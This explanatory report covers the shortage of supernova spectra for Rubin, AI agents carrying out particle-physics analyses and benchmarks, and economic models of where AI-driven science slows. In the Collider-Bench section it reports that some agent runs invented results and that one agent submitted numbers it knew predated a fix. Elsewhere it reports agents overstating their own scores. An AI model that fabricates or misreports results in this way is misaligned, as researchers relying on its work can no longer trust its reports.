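Rubin observes through six color filters, so at any one time it provides at most six numbers to describe an object's color. A spectrograph measures brightness at thousands of wavelengths, enough to show the dips and peaks that identify chemical elements, including those in layers that a star shed before it exploded. Some supernovae have ordinary light curves but unusual spectra, so no classifier could recognize them from their light curves alone.

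A spectrum also gives a precise redshift, the amount by which the expansion of the universe has stretched an object's light. Astronomers use redshifts to study how the universe expanded. They can also estimate redshift from an object's colors, but even an optimistic shared error of 0.005 in those estimates is about 500 times the error in a redshift measured from a galaxy's spectrum.

### A year of supernovae and a year of spectra

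Magill and colleagues expect Rubin to discover about 10 million supernovae in ten years. 4MOST, a European instrument in Chile, and the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) in Arizona will provide a large share of the spectra. Both can observe many objects at once.

Truong and colleagues give two figures for 4MOST, 10,000 and 13,000 type Ia supernovae over five years, or 2,000 to 2,600 a year. If type Ia supernovae make up three quarters of its transients, the total is about 2,700 to 3,500 a year. Hall's team expects DESI's current program to classify roughly 1,000 transients a year, while Truong's team proposes a larger program.

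| Instrument | Transients with spectra per year | Share of a million supernovae |
|---|---|---|
| 4MOST | 2,700–3,500 | about 0.3% |
| DESI, current program | about 1,000 | 0.1% |
| DESI, proposed program | 7,500 | 0.75% |

Together, 4MOST and the current DESI program would cover less than half a percent of Rubin's supernovae. Replacing the current DESI program with the proposed one would raise the share to about 1%. Covering 12%, the proportion now classified on the register, would take 120,000 spectra a year.

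Magill and colleagues expect spectra for a few percent, including spectra taken by other telescopes. Even 2% would require at least 9,000 more spectra a year than 4MOST and the larger DESI program could provide. A good spectrum of a distant supernova can take an hour or more. At an hour each, a telescope that observes one object at a time for ten hours on 300 nights a year could take 3,000 spectra, so 9,000 would occupy three telescopes full time. Brighter supernovae take less time, but these telescopes are also used for other work.

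DESI cannot solve the problem alone, even though it has 5,000 optical fibers that can each collect light from a different object. Galaxies are common enough for it to observe thousands at once, but only a few supernovae bright enough to study are in its field of view at any given moment. Even in the proposed program, 3,100 specially chosen exposures would yield 7,500 transients, or about 2.4 per exposure. DESI would use the other fibers for its main survey of galaxies.

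4MOST should also measure the redshifts of more than 100,000 galaxies where transients occurred, about 20,000 a year, and it can do this after the transients fade. This would give many more supernovae a precise redshift but would not show their types.

Kocevski and colleagues conclude that the field is shifting from being limited by discoveries to being limited by follow-up, and call the shortage of spectra a "severe bottleneck". If follow-up is the slowest stage, finding more supernovae would not increase the number with spectra.

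### What a perfect classifier would change

A perfect classifier would not increase the number of spectra, but it would help astronomers choose better targets. The number of confirmed objects of a particular kind is

confirmed objects = spectra taken × share of targets that are of that kind.

Of the 7,500 transients in the proposed DESI program, 5,600 (about 75%) would be type Ia supernovae. A perfect classifier could therefore increase the yield of type Ia supernovae by at most a third, to 7,500.

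The gain could be far larger for rare objects. Astronomers have found only about 240 tidal disruption events, in which a black hole tears apart a star. If one in a hundred candidates were real, a perfect classifier would reduce the number of spectra needed to confirm each event from 100 to one.

It would also make some spectra unnecessary. Astronomers who wanted only to count supernovae of each broad type could use the labels directly. Spectra would still be needed to measure precise redshifts, to provide chemical evidence about which stars explode and why, and to train and test classifiers. The proposed DESI program would provide about ten times as many classified transients as existing training sets for classifiers that use brightness.

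### How missing spectra limit the measurement of dark energy

Dark energy is the name for whatever is making the universe expand faster and faster. In the standard model of cosmology, its density never changes. Physicists describe it by w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, which should always be −1. To test for change, they often use

w = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a),

where a is the size of the universe relative to today. If dark energy is constant, w₀ is −1 and wₐ is 0. The combined measurements that Truong and colleagues use instead fit best with w₀ = −0.667 and wₐ = −1.09. That would make w −0.67 today and about −1.21 when the universe was half its present size. The result is 3.8σ away from constant dark energy, short of the 5σ needed for a discovery.

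Type Ia supernovae provide part of the evidence because astronomers can work out their distances from their apparent brightness. Rubin should find hundreds of thousands of them, but without spectra, other supernovae will get into the sample. These are generally fainter, so astronomers who mistake them for type Ia will overestimate their distances. Truong and colleagues cite an analysis in which such mistakes shifted wₐ by about 0.1. That shift is tolerable while the uncertainty is a little under 0.3, but it will matter more as measurements improve.

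Errors in redshift cause a second problem. At low redshifts, distance is roughly proportional to redshift, so the resulting error in magnitudes (a logarithmic unit of brightness) is about

(5 / ln 10) × (redshift error / redshift).

At a redshift of 0.1, a redshift error of 0.005 gives an error of 2.17 × 0.05, or 0.11 magnitudes, which is about 5% in distance. This alone exceeds the total allowance for systematic errors in Union3, one of the main supernova collections. A perfect classifier would remove the first problem, but this error would remain.

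A larger sample would not fix either problem. Individual type Ia supernovae differ by about 0.15 magnitudes after corrections, so the random error in the average of N supernovae is 0.15/√N. That is 0.005 magnitudes for 1,000 supernovae, about the same as the uncertainty in calibrating the brightness measurements, and would be 0.0002 for 400,000. But if 3% of the sample were other types of supernova that looked one magnitude fainter, the average would be wrong by 0.03 magnitudes at any sample size.

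Truong and colleagues propose to use DESI to reduce these errors. DESI's current program places a spare fiber on a supernova only if it lies in an area that DESI was already about to observe. Under the proposal, the choice of which planned area to observe next would depend partly on where recent supernovae are. DESI would complete the same survey in a different order, with little or no extra observing time.

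To measure dark energy, the team would use only a part of the sample in which DESI could identify even unusually faint type Ia supernovae. This avoids a bias toward bright ones, which are easier to observe. In a simulation of one year, the current method produced 880 suitable supernovae and the new one produced 2,300. The table shows how far the combined measurements would then be from constant dark energy if the best-fitting values stayed the same.

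| Supernovae added | Without another new sample of nearby supernovae | With one |
|---|---|---|
| 880, current method | 4.5σ | 5.1σ |
| 2,300, proposed method | 5.3σ | 5.9σ |

Only the last figure is clearly sufficient. The test involves two quantities, w₀ and wₐ, so a result has to reach about 5.4σ on this scale to be as unlikely as an ordinary 5σ result.

The forecast could also fail for reasons unrelated to spectra. The best-fitting values may move closer to constant dark energy as more data arrive. Recalibrating one existing supernova collection changed the discrepancy with constant dark energy by 1σ. Time is also short, because DESI's present funding ends in December 2028. Still, the argument for spectra holds whether or not dark energy changes, because the same errors could hide a real change or create a false one.

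### Ways to cope with the shortage

One option is to take lower-quality spectra. A spectrograph's resolution is the wavelength divided by the smallest difference in wavelength it can distinguish. Fortino, Bianco and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can We Go?*, reduced the quality of existing spectra and retrained ABC-SN on them at 16 resolutions and 16 levels of noise. It distinguished ten subtypes with no loss of performance down to a resolution of 50 and a signal-to-noise ratio of 5, and with only a small loss at a resolution of 25.

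This works because the material from a supernova moves so fast that its spectral features are very broad. At 10,000 kilometers per second, about a thirtieth of the speed of light, a feature spreads over roughly a thirtieth of its wavelength, so a much finer resolution adds little to the classification. The spectra in the study had a typical signal-to-noise ratio of about 20. This ratio usually grows with the square root of the exposure time, so a ratio of 5 would take about a sixteenth of the exposure time.

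The saving in practice would be smaller, because a telescope also needs time to move and find its target. The study left out type IIn, a fairly common kind of supernova whose narrow features could disappear at low resolution. Some other subtypes had very few examples, such as type Ibn, for which the test set had only three spectra, all from one supernova. A quick spectrum may therefore be enough to classify a supernova but not to study how the star exploded.

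Astronomers can also use supernovae without spectra and allow for the errors statistically, as the Dark Energy Survey has already done for much of its sample. This works best if they know what their selection misses and how often it lets in the wrong objects. They can estimate both fairly easily for simple rules like those of Magill and colleagues, who avoided machine learning partly because its selections can be hard to model. Truong's team also rejected early machine classification for choosing targets, because it could systematically exclude certain type Ia supernovae, and astronomers would never take the spectra that would reveal the mistake.

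A team looking for a few rare objects can accept such omissions more easily than a team measuring dark energy, so the most accurate classifier is not always the most useful. Using existing telescopes better, as in the DESI proposal, also helps. Kocevski and colleagues describe a nearby supernova whose first spectra came more than a day late because news of it spread slowly. In another case they describe, approval for urgent radio observations could take one to two weeks. Information about which telescopes are available is scattered over many web pages, and astronomers often have to apply to each observatory separately. Faster software can help with some of this, but observatories would also have to change their rules and publish their schedules in a form that software can read.

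More instruments would provide more spectra. An upgraded DESI, which could start in 2029, might observe 7,000 type Ia supernovae a year near their peak, according to Truong and colleagues, but only until it ran out of suitable areas to observe. The Roman and Lazuli space telescopes should measure more distant supernovae, at redshifts above 1. Roman will also find many transients, which will need follow-up.

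## AI agents that carry out whole data analyses, 2025 to 2026

Once an instrument has stored its data, nearly all the remaining work happens on computers, and since 2025 researchers have been handing that work to AI agents. In one of the most complete attempts, *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics*, Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues (2026) gave agents archived collision data and a short request. The agents selected events, estimated backgrounds and uncertainties, calculated the result and wrote it up. The paper's main results are five analyses of data from ALEPH, a detector that ran at CERN's LEP collider in the 1990s, and one analysis of public data from CMS.

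### From a request to a written analysis

A typical request specified the quantity to measure and the location of the data, with a sentence or two about the method. The agents had to decide the rest. Their instructions described how an analysis normally proceeds and which software and conventions physicists expect, much as a research group would for a new student. For the ALEPH data, they could also search a library of 575 papers, conference reports and theses from that experiment.

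The system runs on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the model Claude Opus 4.8. One agent coordinates the work but never writes analysis code. It gives each task to a new agent that has no memory of earlier tasks and receives only the files it needs, because agents tend to overlook instructions in a long text. A shared log records decisions and failed attempts so that later agents don't repeat them.

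| Phase | What happens |
|---|---|
| Strategy | Agents study two or three similar published analyses, plan the event selection and list the sources of uncertainty |
| Exploration | They inspect the data and check their quality |
| Processing | They write and run the selection, estimate backgrounds and test the corrections |
| Expected result | They run the full calculation on simulated data and draft a report |
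| Partial data | They repeat it on a random 10% of the real data |
| Human approval | A physicist approves the analysis, requests changes or stops it |
| Full data | Agents run the approved analysis on all the data |
| Documentation | They produce the final figures and a report of 50 to 100 pages |

The order matters because of blinding, in which physicists settle the method before they look at the real data in the region where the signal should be. The agents worked under the same rule. After the test on 10% of the data, the system stopped and gave a physicist a summary, a draft of the report and a seven-point checklist. It could not continue until the physicist approved, and this was the only point at which the design required human approval.

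Other agents reviewed each phase before the next could begin. A "physics reviewer" saw only the original request and the work, without the instructions or earlier comments, so that it would judge the analysis as an outsider. A "critical reviewer" compared the work with the instructions line by line. A third agent suggested improvements, and a fourth ran automatic checks, for example that no efficiency was above 100%. Two more checked the references and the layout. An "arbiter" decided whether the work passed, needed another round or had to go to a person, but it could not overrule a serious warning from the automatic checks.

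All of these reviewers used the same model as the agents they were reviewing, so they may share that model's blind spots, just as dozens of Galaxy Zoo volunteers shared a preference for anticlockwise spirals.

Each analysis took about 10 hours, including waits for usage limits to reset, on a subscription costing about $200 a month. About 70 analyses could run back to back in a month, at less than $3 each.

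### How the results compare with published ones

Moreno and colleagues compared nine of the agents' values with published ones. They divided each difference by the combined uncertainty,

(agents' value − published value) / √(agents' uncertainty² + published uncertainty²),

so a result of 2 means that the values are two standard deviations apart. Eight of the nine were within that range. The table shows five of the comparisons.

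| Quantity | Agents | Published | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass of the Z boson (GeV) | 91.164 ± 0.040 | 91.189 ± 0.003 | −0.6σ |
| Width of the Z boson (GeV) | 2.451 ± 0.012 | 2.495 ± 0.004 | −3.4σ |
| Share of Z decays to bottom quarks, among decays to quarks | 0.214 ± 0.023 | 0.216 ± 0.001 | −0.1σ |
| Strength of the strong force | 0.106 ± 0.020 | 0.118 ± 0.001 | −0.6σ |
| Higgs signal strength | 1.20 ± 1.13 | 1.01 ± 0.41 | +0.2σ |

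The agents' uncertainties were about 3 to 22 times larger than the published ones, which makes the agreement less impressive, since a value with a wide enough uncertainty agrees with almost anything. For example, the agents' value for the strength of the strong force was about 10% too low, but its uncertainty was almost twice that. Some of the extra uncertainty was unavoidable, because public data sets are often incomplete and lack some of the calibrations the original teams had.

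The Z width was one of only two quantities for which the agents' uncertainty was within a factor of three of the published uncertainty, and it was the one they got wrong. Physicists find the width by measuring how quickly the number of Z bosons falls as the collision energy moves away from the Z mass. The agents selected different shares of events at different energies and did not fully correct for this, so the peak looked too narrow.

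The published values are also well known, and the model may have learned them in training, so these comparisons were not blind in the usual sense. The agents' value for the Z width did not match the published one, which at least suggests that they did not simply copy the published results.

### A Higgs result that changed after unblinding

In the CMS analysis, the agents looked for Higgs bosons decaying into two tau leptons. They measured the signal strength, which is the number of such decays divided by the number the Standard Model predicts. The expected value is 1, and 0 would mean no Higgs signal.

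The first result after unblinding was 0.34 ± 1.20. The agents traced the low value to the background from pairs of top quarks, which can leave the same particles in the detector as the signal. They had taken the size of this background from simulation and assigned it an arbitrary 35% uncertainty. They had also measured it directly, using events with a jet from a bottom quark, but had left this measurement out of the final calculation. Top quarks nearly always produce such jets, and the Higgs selection rejects events that contain them. The measurement gave about 35% fewer top-quark events than the simulation. With less background to subtract, more of the observed events could be signal, and the result rose to 1.20 ± 1.13.

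The second method measures the background in real data, which is standard practice and better than using an arbitrary 35%, and the events it uses contain almost no Higgs signal. Rebuilding the calculation separately with CMS's own statistical software gave the same answer, which checks the arithmetic but not the decision to change the method.

The change still weakens the test, because people and agents are more likely to look for mistakes when a result seems wrong. Suppose the expected value were 1, the true value were 0.5, and every analysis contained one mistake that moved the result either up or down by 0.8. Half of the analyses would give −0.3, which looks wrong, so somebody would find the mistake and correct the result to 0.5. The other half would give 1.3, which is close enough to 1 that nobody would investigate. The average reported value would be 0.9, much closer to the expected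 value than to the true one, even though every correction was justified.

Nobody can know whether the agents would have noticed the unused measurement if the first result had been 1.1. For a clean test, they would have to keep the new method unchanged and apply it to collisions that nobody had examined. Moreno and colleagues report both values, so readers can judge the change.

In this case, the change made little difference to the physics. The first result was already only about half a standard deviation below 1, and even the second is only 1.15 standard deviations from the value expected with no Higgs signal. The episode is more informative about the checks, because the reviewing agents had passed the analysis and a physicist had approved it before anyone noticed that the best background estimate was missing.

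The request for this analysis also gave the agents much more help than the other requests did. It specified how to estimate one of the other backgrounds, how large an uncertainty to put on another, and which published papers to follow.

The group repeated the analysis once with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and once with Claude Fable 5. The Fable run gave a negative signal strength, though it was within about one standard deviation of 1. With only one run per model, these differences may be due to chance as much as to the models' abilities.

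### A measurement with no earlier counterpart

One of the ALEPH analyses produced the first published "Lund jet plane" from collisions of electrons and positrons. A Lund jet plane is a map of the particles a quark repeatedly gives off as it turns into a jet, with the angle of each emission on one axis and its sideways momentum on the other. Experiments at the LHC had already made such maps from proton collisions, but electron-positron collisions are cleaner because there are no proton remnants to add stray particles.

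The agents split each of about 1.3 million events into halves and found an average of 4.75 ± 0.22 emissions per half, which is 9% to 18% more than modern simulation programs predict. Most of the gap would disappear if the programs produced slightly more emissions overall.

There is no earlier value to check this result against. The agents got nearly the same answer with three methods of correcting for the detector's distortions, but all three depended on the same simulation of the detector, the only one available for these data. Comparison with a second simulation would normally be the most important check. Moreno and colleagues therefore call the result a candidate that other physicists should verify.

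A reviewing agent caught one serious mistake in the first draft of the report, which stated that the data ruled out the simulation programs "at high significance". The agent found that this claim came from treating related uncertainties too simply, and the final version omits it.

People chose the question, however. The request itself told the agents that this would be the first measurement of its kind.

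According to the paper, the most characteristic weakness in all the analyses was "correct diagnosis but deferred treatment". The agents identified most of their own serious problems in their reports, but often listed a problem as a limitation and moved on. Similarly, they left the top-quark measurement unused even though they had done the work needed for a better estimate. Fixing some problems would have required another study as large as the original, which the system could not make the agents carry out. The agents were also poor at inspecting images, so they left in some figures that made no sense.

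### Physicists who supervised every step

Badea, Maggi and colleagues (2026) kept people much more closely involved. In *Agentic AI*, they used Claude and OpenAI's Codex to measure thrust in ALEPH data. Thrust describes how close the particles from a collision come to flying out along a single line. The agents wrote all the analysis code and most of the text. The physicists set each task, inspected the output and asked for changes. They also had to approve five kinds of decision, including the event selection and how to combine the uncertainties.

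With these checks, the physicists found things that a final summary might have hidden. They plotted the particles' directions, saw too many at one angle, and traced the excess to a particular part of the detector. They also compared the number of events left after each selection step with ALEPH's published numbers, and the final distribution with ALEPH's 2004 result.

Badea and colleagues chose thrust partly because physicists can measure and calculate it very precisely, which makes mistakes easy to spot. They point out that large uncertainties can hide an AI system's errors. This is the main difficulty in interpreting the nine comparisons above.

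Supervision may also help agents follow up on the problems they find. In *Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics* (Gao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a supervised agent first repeated a published simulation study of Higgs bosons at a proposed collider, matching its four main values to within about 2%. The researchers then asked, without suggesting an answer, whether the detector distorted the quantity being studied. The agent tested possible causes one by one on 200,000 simulated events and found that the largest distortion came from a rule that accepts a muon only if there is little other activity nearby. It then worked out which particles were causing the rule to reject muons. The researchers approved each change to the main analysis and judged whether the proposed tests made sense.

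### Tests with hidden answers

Case studies show what agents can do, but not how often they succeed. *Collider-Bench* (Faroughy, Pang and colleagues, 2026) measured their success rate on ten tasks based on four published CMS searches for new particles. In each task, an agent had to read the paper, simulate the hypothetical particle, apply the paper's event selection and predict how many events CMS should see in each range of a measured quantity. This is hard for people outside CMS because the papers leave out details and the public software only approximates what CMS uses.

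If the agent predicts ŷₖ events in range k and the correct number is yₖ, its error is

√[Σ(ŷₖ − yₖ)² / Σyₖ²].

A perfect answer has an error of 0, and an answer of all zeros has an error of 1. When a physicist supervised Claude Opus 4.7 on the same tasks, the worst error was 0.33, which is the benchmark's passing mark.

In the May 2026 scores, GPT-5.5 passed three of the ten tasks, meaning its average error over three runs was below 0.33. Opus 4.7 working alone passed two, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed one, and the other three models passed none. The comparison favors the supervised runs, because the physicist could compare the predictions with the published values and look for the cause of any discrepancy, while the agents working alone never saw the right answers.

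Most of the errors were in the total number of events, which is roughly

amount of data × production rate × share with the right decay × share passing the selection.

A mistake in any of these factors scales the whole prediction. On one task, Opus 4.7 reproduced the shape of the distribution almost perfectly, with an error of 0.04, but its total error was 11.3 because it predicted about 12 times as many events as it should have. A physicist would probably notice a mistake like this quickly, and an automatic check of the production rate might catch many such mistakes.

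Faroughy and colleagues also had another AI model look for invented results, and it flagged 6% of 364 runs. Most of the flagged runs came from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The two strongest models almost always submitted numbers from real simulations. But in one run, Opus 4.7 found and fixed a mistake in its simulation, then submitted the numbers from before the fix because the corrected version had not finished running. Agents had two and a half hours per task, but the two strongest models used about 35 to 40 minutes on average.

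More recent models do very well on familiar problems. *Reward-Driven Collider Physics Challenges for Self-Improving Agentic AI via Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Liu and Gonski, 2026) tested models including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1-sol and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model had one 30-minute session per task to write a program, which the researchers then ran on hidden data and scored from 0 to 1.

| Task | Models' scores | Comparison |
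|---|---|---|
| Separate Higgs events from background | 0.71–0.73 | 0.73, winner of a 2014 contest |
| Correct a measurement for detector effects | 0.79–0.84 | 0.70, simple method |
| Find an unspecified new particle | 0.20–0.91 | 0.44, simple method |
| Imitate a slow detector simulation | 0–0.74 | 0.64–0.72, published programs |
| Join detector signals into particle tracks | 0–0.77 | 0.86–0.92, leading entries in a 2018 contest |
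| Find zero, one or two new particles in unfamiliar data | 0.49–0.78 | 0.69, the researchers' program |

The first five tasks come from public contests and benchmarks, so solutions may have been in the models' training data. The researchers designed the last task for this study, and only GPT-6.1-sol wrote a program that beat theirs. Most of the models' programs looked for the strongest peak in the data, removed it and searched again, which can miss a second peak that overlaps the first.

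The third task is a form of anomaly detection, and the results varied widely. Some agents overestimated their own scores by as much as 0.55. With real data, there is no hidden answer to reveal such overconfidence. The agents had only half an hour, which is short for such problems, and longer sessions would probably improve some of the scores.

### Agents in astronomy and genetics

*ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published astrophysics papers from the same data. The papers' original authors helped write the tasks. The best models of autumn 2025 scored below 20%. A newer test from Terminal-Bench covers 70 research tasks from several sciences, and Claude Opus 5 completed 30% of them. Stronger models have come out since then.

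Kosmos, a system from the company Edison Scientific, takes a data set and a broad goal, then spends up to 12 hours alternating between analyzing the data and reading the literature. In a genetics example from *Kosmos* (2025), the system used public data on inherited variants to study SOD2, a protein that protects cells from damage. Some people inherit variants that raise their level of a protein, and since inheritance is largely random, comparing them with other people works somewhat like an experiment. Kosmos concluded that more SOD2 in the blood may reduce scarring of the heart muscle, as researchers had already seen in mice. To confirm this in people, researchers would have to change the level of the protein and observe the effect.

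Outside scientists checked 102 statements from Kosmos's reports. They tried to reproduce findings about data with their own analysis, and they searched published work for support for statements about the literature. They judged syntheses, which combine results into an interpretation, only for accuracy.

| Type of statement | Judged accurate |
|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% |
| Literature | 82.1% |
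| Synthesis | 57.9% |

Only 19 of the statements were syntheses, so the last figure is uncertain by about 11 percentage points, but the gap is large enough that it is probably real. Kosmos was least reliable at synthesis, which is the closest of the three to explanation. A reader of its reports would have to check the conclusions most carefully, and those are harder to check than a calculation, which can be rerun.

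### Whether agents can learn scientific judgment

These results might suggest a stable division of labor in which agents do the calculations and people supply the judgment. Moreno and colleagues expect something like this, writing that agents will free physicists to use expert judgment that no AI system can yet replicate.

The division may not last, since the agent that Gao and colleagues supervised already proposed which explanations to test and how. Yue and colleagues also trained a small open model on their search for new particles in unfamiliar data, using automatic scores as the only feedback. After training, its programs crashed less often and used strategies that made more physical sense. On hidden data for the same task, it did about as well as the leading models did without such training. The experiment doesn't show whether the gains would carry over to other tasks.

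This training was possible because a program could score every attempt against known answers. A physicist deciding whether a strange excess is worth another year of work gets much less feedback, and a model learning to make that decision would too.

### What still waits for people

Agents have greatly sped up the work of turning stored data into a draft result, which includes writing the software, selecting events, estimating uncertainties and producing the report. The agents produced a draft in about 10 hours. At ATLAS, this work takes a few months to a year or more, including the reviews that follow the draft.

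It is not known how much sooner physicists would have a result they could rely on. Gao and colleagues give no speed-up because they did not record how much time people spent on their project. Moreno and colleagues did not check most of their agents' analyses as thoroughly as they would check their own publications. One subscription could produce 70 reports a month, each 50 to 100 pages long, for a total of 3,500 to 7,000 pages. Moreno's team expects ideas and human review to become the bottleneck, and would like agents to handle the early rounds of review so that people can concentrate on the difficult points.

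Review is slow partly because agents write new code for each analysis. Menzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics*, point out that somebody has to verify each new program independently, often with no easy way to tell whether its answer is right. They propose giving agents standard tools that physicists have already checked, so that reviewers would only have to verify how the agent used them. In *HEPTABench* (Menzo, Roman and colleagues, 2026), such tools raised Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate on a set of particle-decay calculations from 8% to 79%. GPT-5.5 succeeded every time without them, but even a strong model's work is easier to check when it consists of calls to known tools.

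Other delays have little to do with analysis. Agents cannot recover collisions that a trigger discarded, and they need people to provide new observations and missing calibrations. People still choose most of the questions, approve the important steps and take responsibility for the published result. Moreno and colleagues want students to keep learning to program even if agents write most of the code, because physicists will have to read that code to find its mistakes.

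## Four answers to where AI-driven science would slow down

If AI agents can turn stored data into a draft result within hours, something else will limit the speed of research. That limit could be physical testing, people's ability to check and understand the results, or the need for information that no instrument has collected yet. The heads of several AI companies expect no lasting slowdown, because they think AI would help remove each obstacle in turn.

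### What one slow stage costs

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, model an economy, including its research, as a set of tasks that depend on one another. They call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". If task i produces Yᵢ, total output is

Y = [Σ Yᵢ^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1)).

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set it below 1, so output stays finite even if every task but one produces an infinite amount.

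Suppose research has two equally weighted stages, analysis (Y₁) and testing (Y₂), and σ is ½. Output is then the harmonic mean of the two:

Y = 2 / (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂).

If both stages start at 1, output is 1. If AI makes analysis 100 times as productive, output rises to 2/(0.01 + 1), or 1.98. Infinitely productive analysis would only double output, to 2. Amdahl's law gives the same figures for a project in which analysis takes half the time, because at σ = ½ the two formulas are identical.

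Other values of σ give very different results:

| σ | Output if analysis is 100 times as productive | Infinitely productive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 4.5 | 8 |
| 1 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 30 | No limit |

At σ = 0, the stages form a strict production line, and faster analysis adds nothing unless testing speeds up too.

Analysis becomes a better substitute for testing when doing more of it makes some tests unnecessary. A prediction may be accurate enough that chemists can skip a measurement, or a simulation may replace a prototype. Astronomers have done something similar on a small scale by training software to classify supernovae from poorer spectra, which take less telescope time. But if every new claim needs its own test whatever the analysis shows, σ stays close to zero.

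The slow task can also get faster. Jones and Tonetti describe "new procedures" for old tasks. For example, farmers tilled the soil by hand, then with an ox and a plow, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. Testing thousands of genetic variants together in one batch of cells is a new procedure in this sense. In the two-stage example, doubling testing output would raise the ceiling from 2 to 4.

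Jones and Tonetti fitted their model to US data and estimate that if private businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. They forecast that economic growth will reach only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues past trends. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060, once machines have taken over the last weak links. The historical estimates are uncertain, partly because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks businesses had automated and when.

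Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people still have to decide which hypothesis to test, and that growth accelerates only once the vast majority of weak links are automated. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) cite Jones's calculation that automating all cognitive work, about a third of the US economy, would raise output by only 50%.

Some readers reject the assumptions. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the gap between economists and AI optimists to how seriously economists take weak links. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, while Jones's fastest scenario reaches 13%. The post's forecast is higher mainly because it predicts earlier automation. The formula shows that a few slow tasks can hold back everything else,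 but it cannot settle this dispute because it doesn't show which tasks will stay slow or for how long.

### Physical tests

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay that draws on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, presents testing as the new bottleneck. AI agents have made hypotheses easy to produce in large numbers, but finding out which are right still takes laboratories, money and time.

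José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, led a team that spent most of a decade working out how a family of bacteria spreads antibiotic resistance. In 2024, before the team published its answer, Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, an AI agent that generates and ranks hypotheses. Within two days it returned five explanations, and the one it ranked first matched the team's, which the essay presents as insight that could have saved years. Penadés recognized the right explanation because his team had already done the experiments, and anyone else would still have had five candidates to test.

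Gary Peltz of Stanford used Co-Scientist to look for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. Peltz picked two drugs and Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring and helped liver cells regenerate. This is encouraging, but five drugs is a very small sample. Even if Co-Scientist's picks were no better than random, both effective drugs would be among its three 30% of the time. The drugs would still have to work in patients.

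Agrawal and colleagues have a model of where AI helps in such a search. They write the productivity of science as a product of four terms,

ω = α × β × γ × δ,

for generating questions, ideas, designs and tests. In their example, a team wants a small molecule that will bind to a faulty protein. The idea stage identifies a family of molecules to search, the design stage picks specific candidates, and the last stage tests them physically. The number of possibilities is enormous. With A existing ideas there are 2ᴬ − 1 ways to combine them, which is already more than a billion for 30 ideas. They see AI's main promise in searching such spaces.

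Agrawal and colleagues say that a bottleneck at any stage can lower the productivity of the whole. Yet in a simple product, multiplying any one term by 100 multiplies the total by 100, so the formula alone sets no ceiling. There is a ceiling if one of the terms has a maximum. Suppose a laboratory can test 1,000 molecules a year and one in 1,000 works, so it finds one drug candidate a year. If AI ranks the molecules so well that one in ten of those tested works, the laboratory finds 100. With perfect ranking it would find 1,000, and after that only more tests would help. Better ranking therefore helps much more when successes are rare than when they are common, as with the choice of supernovae for spectra.

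Automated laboratories could raise the number of tests. Google DeepMind, Ginkgo Bioworks and Lila Sciences are investing in them, and the US National Science Foundation has put $100 million toward a national network. According to the DeepMind essay, they suit only some fields, cost a lot to build and are still at an early stage. Robots also cannot make cells grow faster or chemical reactions finish sooner.

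Automation will probably increase the number of experiments more than it shortens each one. If cells need two weeks to grow, a robot can run thousands of cultures side by side, but researchers who need each result before planning the next experiment can complete only 26 rounds a year. So automated laboratories should help most when scientists have many independent ideas to test, as they do with AI agents, and less with a long chain of reasoning about one disease.

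There are two good reasons to doubt that testing will limit everything. Some predictions already replace tests, as AlphaFold's often do for protein shapes. And part of the delay occurs because many scientists struggle to get enough time in existing laboratories. The essay suggests renting out bench space and opening public facilities to more users. Money and better rules could fix some of this without new technology. The company also makes the agents that generate the hypotheses, so it has an interest in presenting that half of the work as nearly solved.

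### Human checking and understanding

*Could AI slow science?* (Narayanan and Kapoor, July 2025) argues that AI may produce many more papers without producing more progress. The rate of publication grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but measures of progress stayed flat or fell. For example, about 90% of the discoveries that won Nobel Prizes in 1970 had been made in the previous 20 years, compared with 50% in 2015. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that each of these measures has flaws. The fall in the Nobel figure could mean that important discoveries have become rarer or that people take longer to recognize them.

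They attribute this to the limit on how much scientists can read. As the number of papers grows, readers rely more on the already famous ones and overlook unusual ideas. Researchers who need many publications for their careers then have a reason to avoid risky projects. AI could worsen both problems. It could also multiply errors, since misuse of machine learning has already led to mistakes in more than 600 papers across 30 fields.

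Some evidence suggests that AI helps scientists more than it helps science. According to Programmable Mutter's *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science*, a study by Evans and co-authors found that scientists who use AI publish more, attract more citations and win promotion sooner, but their work covers a narrower range of questions. These findings are only correlations, and ambitious scientists may be more likely both to use AI and to choose popular topics.

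A reader of the essay replied that it describes AI like the language models of mid-2025, while the executives it criticizes meant much more capable future systems. This is a fair answer to the argument about errors, since better models should make fewer of them. It is a weaker answer to the argument about attention, because that problem gets worse as AI makes good papers easier to write, unless AI helps people read and judge papers as much as it helps them write.

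The preprint server arXiv, where physicists and mathematicians post papers before peer review, is under strain. In July 2026 it announced that authors who submit unchecked AI output risk a one-year suspension, CERN Courier reported. On October 1 it limited each submitter to two new papers a month. When announcing the limit, it reported 40,363 submissions for September, about double the number two years earlier. Submissions rose again in October, to 42,152, according to Times Higher Education. A limit per person does little to reduce the total if many people each submit one or two papers.

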